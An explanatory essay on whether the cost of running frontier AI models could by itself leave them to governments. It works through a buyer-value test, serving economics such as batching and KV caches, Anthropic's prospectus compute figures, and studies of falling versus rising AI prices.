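# Would inference cost alone restrict the most capable AI systems to governments?

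## What would it mean for cost alone to leave the best AI to governments?

Inference cost is the money spent on chips, electricity and staff to run a finished artificial intelligence model. The best models tend to use more computing per task than their predecessors did. If that trend continued far enough, the best systems would be so expensive to run that only governments would use them, even without a law or secrecy order to keep others out. Whether that could happen depends on who would pay how much, and for what, so the claim needs to be more precise than "only governments could afford it".

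### Why each use of a model costs money

Developers build a model once, through training, and then run it many times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, the most computationally intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Inference is the use of those weights to respond to a request. Both training and inference require processing power, called "compute". "Frontier models" are the most capable models at a given time.

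Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains to users how the Claude models, sold by the leading American developer Anthropic, generate a reply. Software first splits the request into tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes through the model's weights. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output of a 200-token reply costs less than a cent.

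Hard tasks take far more than 200 tokens because current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they open files, run tests and check their own work. As Hallie points out, all of this is billed as output tokens at the ordinary rate. Fable 5.2 ranks first in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile of the model by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It is also the most expensive of the 73 models that the firm compares on cost. At its highest setting, it took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per test task.

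In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, contrasted ordinary software with AI that relies on heavy inference. An extra copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, so almost all of what a new customer pays is profit. Ord compared inference-heavy AI to hammers, where some of the money goes into the design but each hammer still costs money to make. The policy writer Anton Leicht drew a commercial lesson from the same difference in his 2026 essay *Cut Off*. Microsoft could license its programs to any country that paid, because each extra customer cost it little. A frontier developer has to find chips for each new customer, so an interested buyer has less influence over it.

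### A test for exclusion by cost

Ord judges the effect of a new system by comparing its cost with human wages. A system that did human-level work for 10 cents an hour would spread through the economy at once, while one that cost $10,000 an hour might change little at first. But some buyers would pay even very high prices. When asked to imagine an AI that cost a million dollars an hour, Ord suggested using it for a six-hour demonstration before the United Nations General Assembly, for $6 million. A large company could also pay that much if it had a use worth the money, so a high price would reduce the number of uses without limiting them to governments.

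Three quantities settle the matter for any single task. Let C be what it costs to run the task, P the most that any private buyer would pay for the result, and G the most that any government would pay. Cost closes the task to private buyers and leaves it open to states only if

P < C ≤ G.

Cost alone leaves the best AI to governments only when C is above P but no higher than G. If C is no higher than P, some company, bank, university or rich individual buys, and if C is above both P and G, nobody does. G must therefore be larger than P, which means some government must be willing to pay more than any private buyer in the world.

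C is the serving cost, meaning what the operator spends, and the price may be higher. Suppose an operator charges $90,000 for a task that costs it $50,000. A customer willing to pay up to $70,000 is excluded by the operator's margin, and a competitor with a similar model could win that customer. "Would pay" also has to mean being able to pay, not just wanting to. A start-up that cannot raise $50,000 is excluded however good its idea, though a lender or a larger partner then has a reason to provide the money.

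Suppose, to illustrate the test, that running a task costs $50,000 and the result is worth $20,000 to a small software firm, $5 million to a drug company and $1 million to an intelligence agency. This would be a very large job by present standards, since $50,000 buys 1.25 billion output tokens at Fable 5.2's rate. The drug company and the agency would both buy, so cost would exclude the small firm but not all businesses.

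If the cost rises to $2 million, the agency drops out and the drug company is the only customer left. With these buyers, no cost would leave the government as the only customer, because the company would pay up to $5 million (P) and the agency only up to $1 million (G). Rising cost first removes the buyers willing to pay least, and a public body can easily be among them.

Other tasks would satisfy the inequality. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a study of the weak points in a rival's air defences costs $1 million to run and is worth $30 million to a defence ministry but only $200,000 to the highest lawful private bidder. Cost alone would leave that task to the state. This would hardly affect private industry, because drug companies could still buy access to the same model for work that repays its cost. For the model to be government-only, the inequality must hold for nearly all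 the valuable tasks it can do. That condition is hard for a general-purpose system to meet, because one sufficiently profitable use in a single industry is enough to sustain a commercial market.

The condition must also last. If the cost of the air-defence study halved every year, it would fall below $200,000 in the third year and the private buyer could buy it. Ord expected new groups of users to arrive in this way as the cost of a given system dropped from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000. He warned that such reductions eventually reach a floor, that nobody knows where it is, and that it might still be too expensive for almost all tasks. The cost of using the best model available at the time could also rise even as existing capabilities become cheaper.

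Only two or three governments might be able to afford a model that passed the test. G is the bid of the richest or keenest state, and most states may be unable to bid nearly as much. Leicht considered a market in which frontier tokens go only to buyers who can bear the cost or turn the tokens into revenue. He bet that neither European businesses nor governments still unused to the idea of million-dollar AI subscriptions would be among them.

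### When keeping the model available costs too much

Besides paying to run each task, an operator has to reserve chips for the model, employ engineers and protect the weights, however many customers it has. Call the yearly cost of these F, and let M be the amount private customers pay each year beyond the running cost of their tasks. If M is less than F, no company will offer the model commercially, even though private customers would pay the running cost of many individual tasks. A government can keep the model available by paying the difference. Hypothetically, if F is $3 billion and M is $2 billion, the government would pay $1 billion a year.

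Whether M covers F depends on how many customers stay as prices rise. Ord calculated that a service at ten times the price would bring in less revenue if it kept fewer than a tenth of its customers, and twice as much if it kept a fifth. He did not claim to know which would happen.

Developers do face this kind of exposure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that the company has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay much of that however little customers use its models. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from business customers who pay for what they use. Many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, so a slump in demand would hurt the company. But the commitments cover everything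 the company does, including research, and chips that one model leaves idle can run another. F for a single model is therefore a fraction of the total, and the operator can lower it by giving the model fewer chips.

Another difficulty with the fixed-cost route to a government-only model is that private customers reduce the government's bill. In the invented case, they still contribute $2 billion a year, so a treasury that sent them away would have to pay $3 billion instead of $1 billion. It therefore has good reason to let them stay, and the result is a subsidised model that companies still use. Cost alone excludes private customers only when they bring in less than it costs to serve them. If the state requires sole use in return for its money, the contract, rather than cost, excludes other buyers. The state could also require the opposite, that the model be open to others. In an earlier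 post, *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht foresaw calls for the state to provide AI to people who couldn't afford the market price.

### What a buyer may lack

Having no access to the best AI can mean that the developer does not sell to you and has not published the model's weights. Anyone may download an open-weight model, which is one with published weights, but that access can still be of little use. Leicht argued in an earlier post that countries gain little from the right to run a model if they have no data centres able to run it.

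Other buyers have the model but not its highest effort setting. The effort setting controls how much work the model puts into a request. In Hallie's illustration, the same prompt uses roughly seven times as many tokens at the higher of two effort settings. For a while, anyone could get the best assistant for about $20 a month. Then OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put the version that used the most inference behind a subscription at ten times the price. How much customers lose without the highest setting varies by model. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers, describes five levels, the top one with no constraint on token use. It advises users of Fable 5.2 to keep that level for rare cases because it often brings only a small gain over the level below. Other systems have benefited from much larger increases in compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, pointed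 to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without its scores levelling off.

Finally, a buyer may be unable to run enough copies to matter. Once a developer has trained a model, it can use the training chips to run a great many copies at the same time; Ord cites an estimate of "millions" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. At an invented rate of $50 an hour, one copy working around the clock costs $438,000 a year, which a mid-sized law firm could afford, but 10,000 copies cost about $4.4 billion, which very few organisations could. *Cut Off* describes a future roughly like this, in which everyone gets the model a few months after its development but many lack the tokens to use it well. A state's budget would matter most for buying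 in bulk. However, the inequality still applies, with C as the cost of all the copies, and the largest companies also buy in bulk.

### Four reasons for going without

Price is only one of the things that can keep a buyer from using a model. To help distinguish it from the others, we can ask what would happen if a private customer offered to pay the full serving cost plus a normal profit.

If a customer can buy access by offering enough money, price was the obstacle, and cost excludes customers who cannot match the offer. If the seller takes the order but puts the customer in a queue or under a quota, access is being rationed because there are too few chips to serve everyone at the posted price. Claude subscribers face a mild form of rationing, since everything Claude reads or writes for them counts toward a usage limit, as Anthropic explains in its online course. A seller could end the queue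 by raising the price until enough customers gave up, so rationing can turn into exclusion by cost.

The developer may also refuse to sell because it fears that the customer will use the model for cyberattacks or train a cheaper rival on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. Or a state may forbid a sale that the developer wants to make. A higher bid would not remove either obstacle. If one of these obstacles leaves a model to governments alone, that is not evidence that cost alone would do so, however expensive the model is to run.

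Leicht attributes the narrowing of access to scarce compute, security worries and the involvement of the US government, and argues that each reinforces the others. A company that is short of chips gives up less revenue when it withholds a model it considers dangerous, so the restrictions that developers imposed in 2026 need to be examined case by case. Ord was most concerned about uses outside the open market. A developer might spend a million times the usual inference on an important problem of its own, or its home government might want the same service, and the public might not hear of either. In the first case, the user is a private company that can evidently bear the cost.

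## What does it cost to run a frontier model?

Most of C, the cost of serving a task, is the cost of chip time. An operator pays for a machine by the hour, so the cost of a token is the hourly cost divided by the number of tokens the machine produces in that hour. Rents for similar chips differ by a factor of two or three, but the number of tokens produced per hour can differ by a factor of several hundred, depending mostly on how many requests the machine handles at once.

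### From prompt to reply

The model first reads the prompt in a stage called prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can process all its tokens in parallel. For each token, they compute numbers called keys and values, which the model later uses to relate new tokens to earlier ones. The chips keep these numbers in memory as the "KV cache". Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole prompt for every token of the reply.

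In the next stage, decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time. For every new token, the chips move the model's weights and the KV cache from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. One token needs so little arithmetic that these circuits spend most of their time waiting for data. Prices reflect the difference between the two stages. According to the data firm PitchBook (2026), Anthropic charges five times as much for a token Opus writes as for one it reads, and the ratio is six for OpenAI's Sol and Luna.

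Operators cut this waste by batching, which means working on many requests together. The chips fetch the weights once and use them to produce the next token of every reply in the batch, so the requests share the time that fetch takes. Batching doesn't reduce the reading of KV caches in the same way, because each cache holds a different customer's text and the chips have to read them all.

### A worked example

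*Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, quantifies these steps for Kimi K2.6 running on an Nvidia GB200 rack. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the rack links 72 chips. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading all the weights once takes 0.868 milliseconds.

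Each request in the example has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000. Its KV cache averages about 280 megabytes, which takes roughly another 0.0005 milliseconds to read. A reply of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 such steps, so for a batch of B requests the time spent moving data is about

868 + 0.5B milliseconds.

Reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds, whether for one request or 400. A single request takes about 869 milliseconds in total, or 1,150 tokens a second. A batch of 400 takes 1,068 milliseconds and yields 400,000 tokens, or about 375,000 a second. Batching therefore makes each customer wait a fifth of a second longer, but cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 325.

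Reading the 400 prompts takes about 400 milliseconds of arithmetic, but this need not add to the total. The operator can schedule it when decode leaves the arithmetic circuits idle, a technique called chunked prefill. The saving from larger batches ends at about 870 requests, where arithmetic takes as long as moving data.

The factor of 325 is an upper estimate because Kimi is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its weights belong to separate groups, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them, so a lone request doesn't need all 500 gigabytes at every step. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for the share of experts that the chips have to read. If each token uses one expert in s, chosen at random, the expected share for B requests processed together is 1 − (1 − 1/s)^B. With an illustrative s of 50, one request needs 2% of the experts, 100 requests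 need 87%, and 400 need practically all of them.

Real machines also fall short of their specifications. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version. The model fit best when it assumed that the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, plus a 5-millisecond delay at each step for communication and other overheads.

Converting these figures into dollars requires an hourly rent per chip. Erdil assumed $2 an hour for an H100, a chip one generation older than those in the GB200 rack. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the medical software company Winning Health, found that cloud platforms charged between $2.82 and $5.64 an hour for chips comparable to the still older A800. At $5 an hour per chip, which may be too low for newer hardware, the rack costs $360 an hour, or 10 cents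 a second. Every dollar figure below is proportional to this rent. The "with losses" columns apply Epoch's three corrections to the same example.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, ideal | Cost per million tokens, ideal | Tokens per second, with losses | Cost per million tokens, with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | $87 | 127 | $790 |
| 10 | 11,500 | $8.70 | 1,260 | $79 |
| 100 | 109,000 | $0.92 | 12,400 | $8.10 |
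| 400 | 375,000 | $0.27 | 46,700 | $2.10 |

The losses raise all the costs, but batching is still much cheaper because the requests in a batch share the 5-millisecond delay as well as the work of reading the weights. Even if a lone request had no weights to read, the delay alone would bring its cost to $500 per million tokens, more than 230 times the cost in a batch of 400.

A busy commercial operator can do better than the bottom row. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass, triples decode speed at a given batch size. Epoch estimates that with this technique and enough customers, the rack would produce about 400,000 tokens a second after losses. That works out to 25 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of reading the prompts.

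Experiments on small machines show a weaker version of the same effect. Zhuang and colleagues ran 2,993 medical requests through their model WiNGPT-3.5 on two A800 chips. Increasing the number of simultaneous requests from eight to 48 cut the total time from 2,034 seconds to 774, which reduced the cost by 62%.

### Who can fill the machine

An operator that reserved a model for a handful of officials would pay hundreds of dollars per million tokens, while a busy competitor could produce them for two dollars or less. That gives developers a reason to sell widely, and so does committing to computing capacity in advance. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and compares the company to an airline that must pay for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full.

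But a defence ministry or a large bank would fill a batch of 400 by itself if it kept 400 automated agents running around the clock. On the figures in the table, it would pay about $2 per million tokens, several times the cost on a fully loaded rack but a tiny fraction of what the lone user would pay. Batching therefore raises the cost per token of very narrow use, but it does little to stop a state with enough work from running a model for itself at a reasonable cost per token.

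The total bill matters as well as the cost per token, and it is modest for a model of Kimi's size. Renting the whole rack for a year at $5 per chip-hour would cost about $3.2 million. A customer with less work would need less hardware. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold Kimi's weights, and would cost about $140,000 a year at Erdil's figure of $2 per chip-hour. Many private companies could afford that even if the machine sat idle most of the day. Leading closed models are probably larger, but Epoch's guesses about price and profit imply that a GPT-5.5 token costs only about four times as much to serve as a Kimi token.

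Most buyers don't need their own machine because they can pay by the token. Suppose a small firm sends ten requests a day, each the size of the one in the example. Renting the rack would cost it $8,640 a day. At Moonshot's price of $4 per million output tokens, the ten replies would cost 4 cents, plus a charge for reading the prompts. The operator can sell such small amounts because it batches the firm's requests with other customers' requests. It needs enough customers in total to cover the machine's high fixed cost, but no single customer has to be large.

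An intelligence agency or private laboratory that refuses to share hardware with outsiders because it has secrets to protect must fill its own batches of requests or pay for unused capacity.

Heavy users may prefer to own their chips. Zhuang and colleagues estimate that an A800 in constant use costs about $0.79 an hour to own, counting the purchase price, electricity and maintenance. At 28% use, each useful hour costs $2.82, which equals the lowest rent in their comparison. The estimate leaves out the server around the chip, the network and the staff, so the true break-even rate of use is higher than 28%. Owning suits users with steady demand, including some governments and the largest companies.

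### What raises the bill

Customers who want fast answers pay more per token. In Erdil's simplest case, a model on a single chip, producing a token takes as long as reading the weights or doing the arithmetic for the whole batch, whichever is longer. Adding requests to the batch makes each token cheaper without slowing generation until the two times are equal, after which it only slows generation.

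An operator can make a model run faster by splitting it across more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to read. But the chips must exchange partial results several times in every layer, which takes longer with more chips, and eventually the added delay outweighs the gain. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Erdil calculates a top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. For the original GPT-4, whose design Erdil takes from an outside report, the top speed is 56 tokens a second on 173 chips. A very rich buyer can therefore run more copies of a model, but can't speed up any one copy beyond a certain point on given hardware.

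In this simple version of the theory, running at top speed costs only about three times the minimum per token. Erdil considers that unrealistic. The links between chips can carry a limited amount of data, and larger batches give them more to carry, so an operator that wants speed has to keep batches small and lose some of the savings from batching. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues on an older model, WiNGPT-2.7, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 128 cut the cost of the medical test from 61 cents to 17 but slowed each reply from 31 tokens a second to 7.

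Larger models cost more to run for two reasons: they need more arithmetic, and their maximum speed is lower. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight in use. As a rule of thumb, the minimum time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. Erdil checked this rule against published results for three versions of Google's PaLM. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, which is close to what the rule predicts. A trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model may use only a small part of its weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but the operator still needs enough memory for all of them.

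Prompt length can affect cost more than model size. The KV cache grows with the length of the text, and the arithmetic that relates each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of that length. In Epoch AI's example, lengthening the prompt from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens reduces the largest useful batch from about 870 requests to 130. Epoch also estimated that if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips worldwide served Kimi, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Each output token therefore takes 40 times as much chip time with the longer prompts, which at the $5 rent raises the cost of a million output tokens from 25 cents to about $10.

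This affects the most valuable uses, since AI agents that write software often work with very long texts. These agents may cost less to run than the factor of 40 implies, because Epoch treats every request as new. In a long session, the operator can keep much of the KV cache from one step to the next and avoid reprocessing the same files.

Longer reasoning adds tokens and lengthens the text that the model must keep in memory. Zhuang and colleagues tested WiNGPT-3.0, a model that writes out a detailed chain of reasoning, on the same medical requests as their newer WiNGPT-3.5. WiNGPT-3.0 produced 4.3 times as many output tokens and cost ten times as much, $3.47 against 34 cents. Part of the cost difference arose because the operator could run only 16 requests together, instead of 48, while keeping replies acceptably fast. The reasoning model also scored lower, 69.6 against 76.2. Zhuang and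 colleagues think the reasoning model suits complex cases better than routine ones.

These effects multiply. If a hypothetical new model used four times the arithmetic per token, wrote ten times as many tokens and had to run in batches that doubled the cost of each token, a task that used to cost $1 would cost $80. That would put many customers off, but it would still be far less than a company pays a specialist for a week's work. The higher price would give governments an advantage only if private buyers had no tasks worth $80.

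### What customers pay

The figures so far are costs, but customers pay prices, and the difference matters for the test of exclusion. If investors are subsidizing prices below cost, today's customers may be using models they couldn't afford at full price, and some would stop using them once the subsidy ended. If prices are well above cost, providers could lower them, and current prices overstate how hard the best models are to afford.

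For open-weight models, competition limits the gap between price and cost, because any operator with suitable chips can offer the same model. Erdil estimated that providers of Llama 3 were charging less than twice the rent on the chips.

The cost of running closed models is harder to judge. Epoch guesses that OpenAI's GPT models have a gross margin of 50%, meaning that serving costs are half of the price, and that Moonshot sells Kimi at close to cost. Neither guess is based on company accounts. The guess about Moonshot is also hard to reconcile with the worked example, in which a full rack produces tokens for 25 cents per million and Moonshot charges $4. Long prompts, idle hours and less efficient chips could explain much of the difference, but Moonshot may also be earning more than Epoch supposes.

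PitchBook points out that a developer that cuts its price may have better hardware or be using its machines more fully, or it may be accepting a smaller margin. A price cut alone therefore doesn't show that a model costs less to run.

The best evidence on a frontier developer comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its stock market prospectus of October 26, and from an amendment a week later. Anthropic reports its revenue divided by its spending on computing, a ratio it calls "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, a ratio of 2.08. The research firm Sacra reports that computing cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter and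 the ratio fell to 1.72.

Sacra warns that the ratio is not a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. But the ratio does limit how much Anthropic could be subsidizing its customers. All of its computing came to 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third, so the part used to serve customers came to no more than that. As a group, customers therefore paid considerably more than the cost of the computing that served them.

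Serving has other costs besides computing, such as support staff and payments to the firms that distribute Anthropic's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, which brings in over two fifths of Anthropic's revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly criticise the company for not disclosing how much it pays each of them. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. Serving would then cost 56% of revenue, which is more than the company spent on all its computing, so the estimate could be right only if the other costs were substantial.

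If the third-quarter average applied to Claude Fable 5.2, the computing for a million output tokens, which sell for $40, would cost at most about $23, and the computing for a $26.54 test task would cost at most about $15. But an average can hide large differences between products. The filing doesn't give token volumes or the revenue or cost per token, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, heavy users of flat-rate subscriptions cost more than they pay. Strauss and O'Reilly want American regulators to require such figures, just as they already require oil and gas producers to report the average price and production cost of a barrel.

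Anthropic has also spent little of its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. OpenAI, by contrast, had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports of its audited accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors were clearly covering much of OpenAI's spending. Those costs include research and training, however, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI was selling tokens for less than it cost to produce them.

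The cost of serving a model can also rise when the model has not changed. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributed the change mainly to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations and $5 billion of computing bought at short notice. The short-notice computing made up about half of Anthropic's computing bill for the quarter and cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts.

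## Are the best models getting cheaper or dearer to use?

Serving costs on a single date don't show whether the best models are becoming unaffordable, because prices change from month to month. The trend also differs between two kinds of price. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price, on a given date, of reaching a stated level of performance, such as 60% on a particular science exam. The frontier price is the cost of completing a task with the best model available at the time. Since 2024, fixed-capability prices have fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, while frontier prices have mostly risen. A buyer who can't afford the frontier price today has to wait for the fixed-capability price of the same work to fall.

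### The price of a given result

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study first released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, estimates how fast the price of a given level of AI capability falls. It calculates what it would have cost to run many models on three tests at various dates between April 2024 and November 2025. The tests were GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions; AIME, here practice papers for an American school mathematics contest; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models must fix real faults in open-source software.

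The calculation needs token counts and past prices. Epoch AI publishes the number of tokens each model read and wrote during a test. Artificial Analysis lists providers' prices, but its past lists are hard to get, so the group recovered them from the Internet Archive. They multiplied the token counts by the prices of each model's cheapest provider and added a new data point whenever a model's price changed. That gave them 138 points from 93 models for GPQA-Diamond, but only 21 points from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

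They then fitted this equation to each test separately:

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

Here the price is the cost of running the whole test once, t is time in years, and the fit determines a, b and c. The b term accounts for better models costing more, so c measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time. That price falls by a factor of e^(−c) a year, so a c of −1.67 means a factor of 5.3. The logit of a score p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It stretches the top of the scale, where progress is harder, so going from 98% to 99% counts for about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

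The main estimates exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer who cared about price would have ignored it. Each figure in the table is the factor by which the price of reaching a given score fell in a year.

| Test | Best-value models | 90% interval | Data points | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
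| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.68 to 32.2 | 13 | too few | 1.6 |

At the central estimate, a GPQA-Diamond run that cost $10 would cost $1.88 a year later and 35 cents a year after that.

The software estimate is much less certain. A factor below 1 means that the price rose, so the interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from a 47% rise a year to a 32-fold fall. The group had only 13 data points and no historical prices for reusing text that a model has already processed, which accounts for much of the cost of this test. Of the three tests, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to the paid work that AI agents do.

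Prices fell more slowly across all models than across the best-value ones. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many developers were prioritizing something other than a low price for a given test score, such as quick replies. A buyer who picks a new model at random therefore saves less than one who compares models for value.

The rate also depended on how good the result was. When the group sorted models by their GPQA-Diamond scores, the price of results fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. Each band contains few models, so both rates are rough. But if the pattern holds, the abilities that cost most when they are new also become affordable fastest. On AIME, a model that cost 10 cents to test could match the result that a model costing $1 to test had achieved about three months earlier.

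### Why Epoch AI's range is higher

Epoch AI had earlier measured the same kind of trend on six benchmarks and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on those questions. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens.

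The two studies differ in large part because Epoch compared prices per token, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared the price of completing a test. Newer models use more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls by a factor of 40 but each answer takes four times as many tokens, the price per answer falls only by a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues also note that Epoch's data begin earlier and may include unusually rapid price falls from the technology's first years. That can't explain the top of Epoch's range, though, because Epoch found its fastest falls in the most recent year of its data. The steepest appears to be in the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions, which fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to 12 cents that December, within the period the MIT group studied.

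A better explanation for the 900 is that it rests on only four models in seven months. The actual fall over that period was about 62-fold, and the factor reaches the hundreds only if the trend is extended to a full year. Epoch doubted that the fastest falls would last. The MIT group fitted each trend to almost ten times as many models, so one unusually cheap model affects the result less. Even so, results differ from test to test. In 2025 estimates cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Erol and colleagues found yearly falls of 24.5 times on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23 times on another.

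All these studies treat two models as equal if they get the same score. But a small model may match an older, larger one on an exam and still be worse at other work. If so, the price of equally useful help has fallen less than these figures suggest.

### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate falling serving costs from shrinking profit margins, since competition should keep the prices of these models close to cost. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 a year on AIME.

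Some of that saving came from better chips. The group assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by 1.43 leaves a yearly factor of 3.2 on GPQA-Diamond and 3.3 on AIME, which they attribute to algorithms. By that they mean anything apart from hardware that gets the same result from less computing, including better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation.

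They estimate the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open ones. The table allows a similar comparison between all best-value models and the open ones among them. On GPQA-Diamond, hardware, algorithms and competition then multiply out as

1.43 × 3.22 × 1.15 = 5.3,

and on AIME as

1.43 × 3.28 × 2.49 = 11.7.

The serving cost therefore fell by closer to a factor of five on both tests, and much of the larger fall on AIME comes from the last term. That term is labelled "competition", but it may also reflect better algorithms that the companies selling closed models have found and their open rivals have not.

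The factor of three for algorithms is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA-Diamond. It also depends on the allowance for hardware, which the group took from a 2024 note by Robi Rahman whose title describes performance per dollar as improving by around 30% a year. Read literally, that is a factor of 1.3, which would leave about 3.5 for algorithms.

Progress appears slower when measured by energy use. A 2025 study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that models became 3.1 times more energy-efficient between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant, a factor of about 1.8 a year.

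### Chip generations and number formats

A yearly factor of 1.43 for hardware looks small beside the gains chip makers announce, some of which come from shorter number formats. A chip stores each of a model's weights in a fixed number of bits. The trillion weights of Kimi K2.6, the Chinese model in Epoch AI's worked example, take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each and would take up 1,000 at eight.

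The longer format would double the time needed to read the weights, from 0.87 to 1.74 milliseconds. In the ideal case of 400 requests with 1,000-token replies, the total time would rise from 1,068 to 1,936 milliseconds if the stored text stayed the same size, and each token would cost 81% more.

Chips also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. But shorter numbers are less precise, and developers can't halve their length many more times, since four bits can represent only 16 different values.

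Nvidia reports 2026 results from a benchmark, designed by Artificial Analysis, that counts how many AI agents a machine can serve at a required speed. Running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nvidia's GB300 rack served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the previous-generation H200. Nvidia credits the fast links between the rack's 72 chips, software that spreads the model's experts across them, and the use of four- and eight-bit numbers.

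Estimates for the next machine, the Vera Rubin rack, vary widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it produced up to about 5.7 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's machines, reported a factor of 10 over Blackwell, the GB300's chip family, on the older model DeepSeek R1. Nvidia reported a factor of up to 30, which it published before outside reviewers had checked it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Nvidia also claimed that a million tokens would cost up to 35 times less.

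The required speed probably accounts for part of the spread. Nvidia's factor of 30 applies when every user receives 160 tokens a second. An older machine can deliver that speed only with small, expensive batches, so the gap would be smaller if users received fewer tokens a second.

Tokens per megawatt also differ from tokens per dollar. If a new rack produced 5.7 times as many tokens per megawatt but cost twice as much to rent per megawatt, the cost per token would fall by a factor of 2.85. Operators also keep older chips in service for years, so their average cost per token falls more slowly than the cost on the newest machines.

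### The price of a record result

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test. That cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though the price per token generally fell.

The cost of matching an old record can fall while the cost of setting a new one rises. Suppose that inference becomes ten times cheaper, but improving on the record by 1% takes 100 times as much of it. If the old record cost $1 to achieve, repeating it now costs 10 cents, while the new record costs $10. Such steep increases are plausible because test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computing used, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing as the one before.

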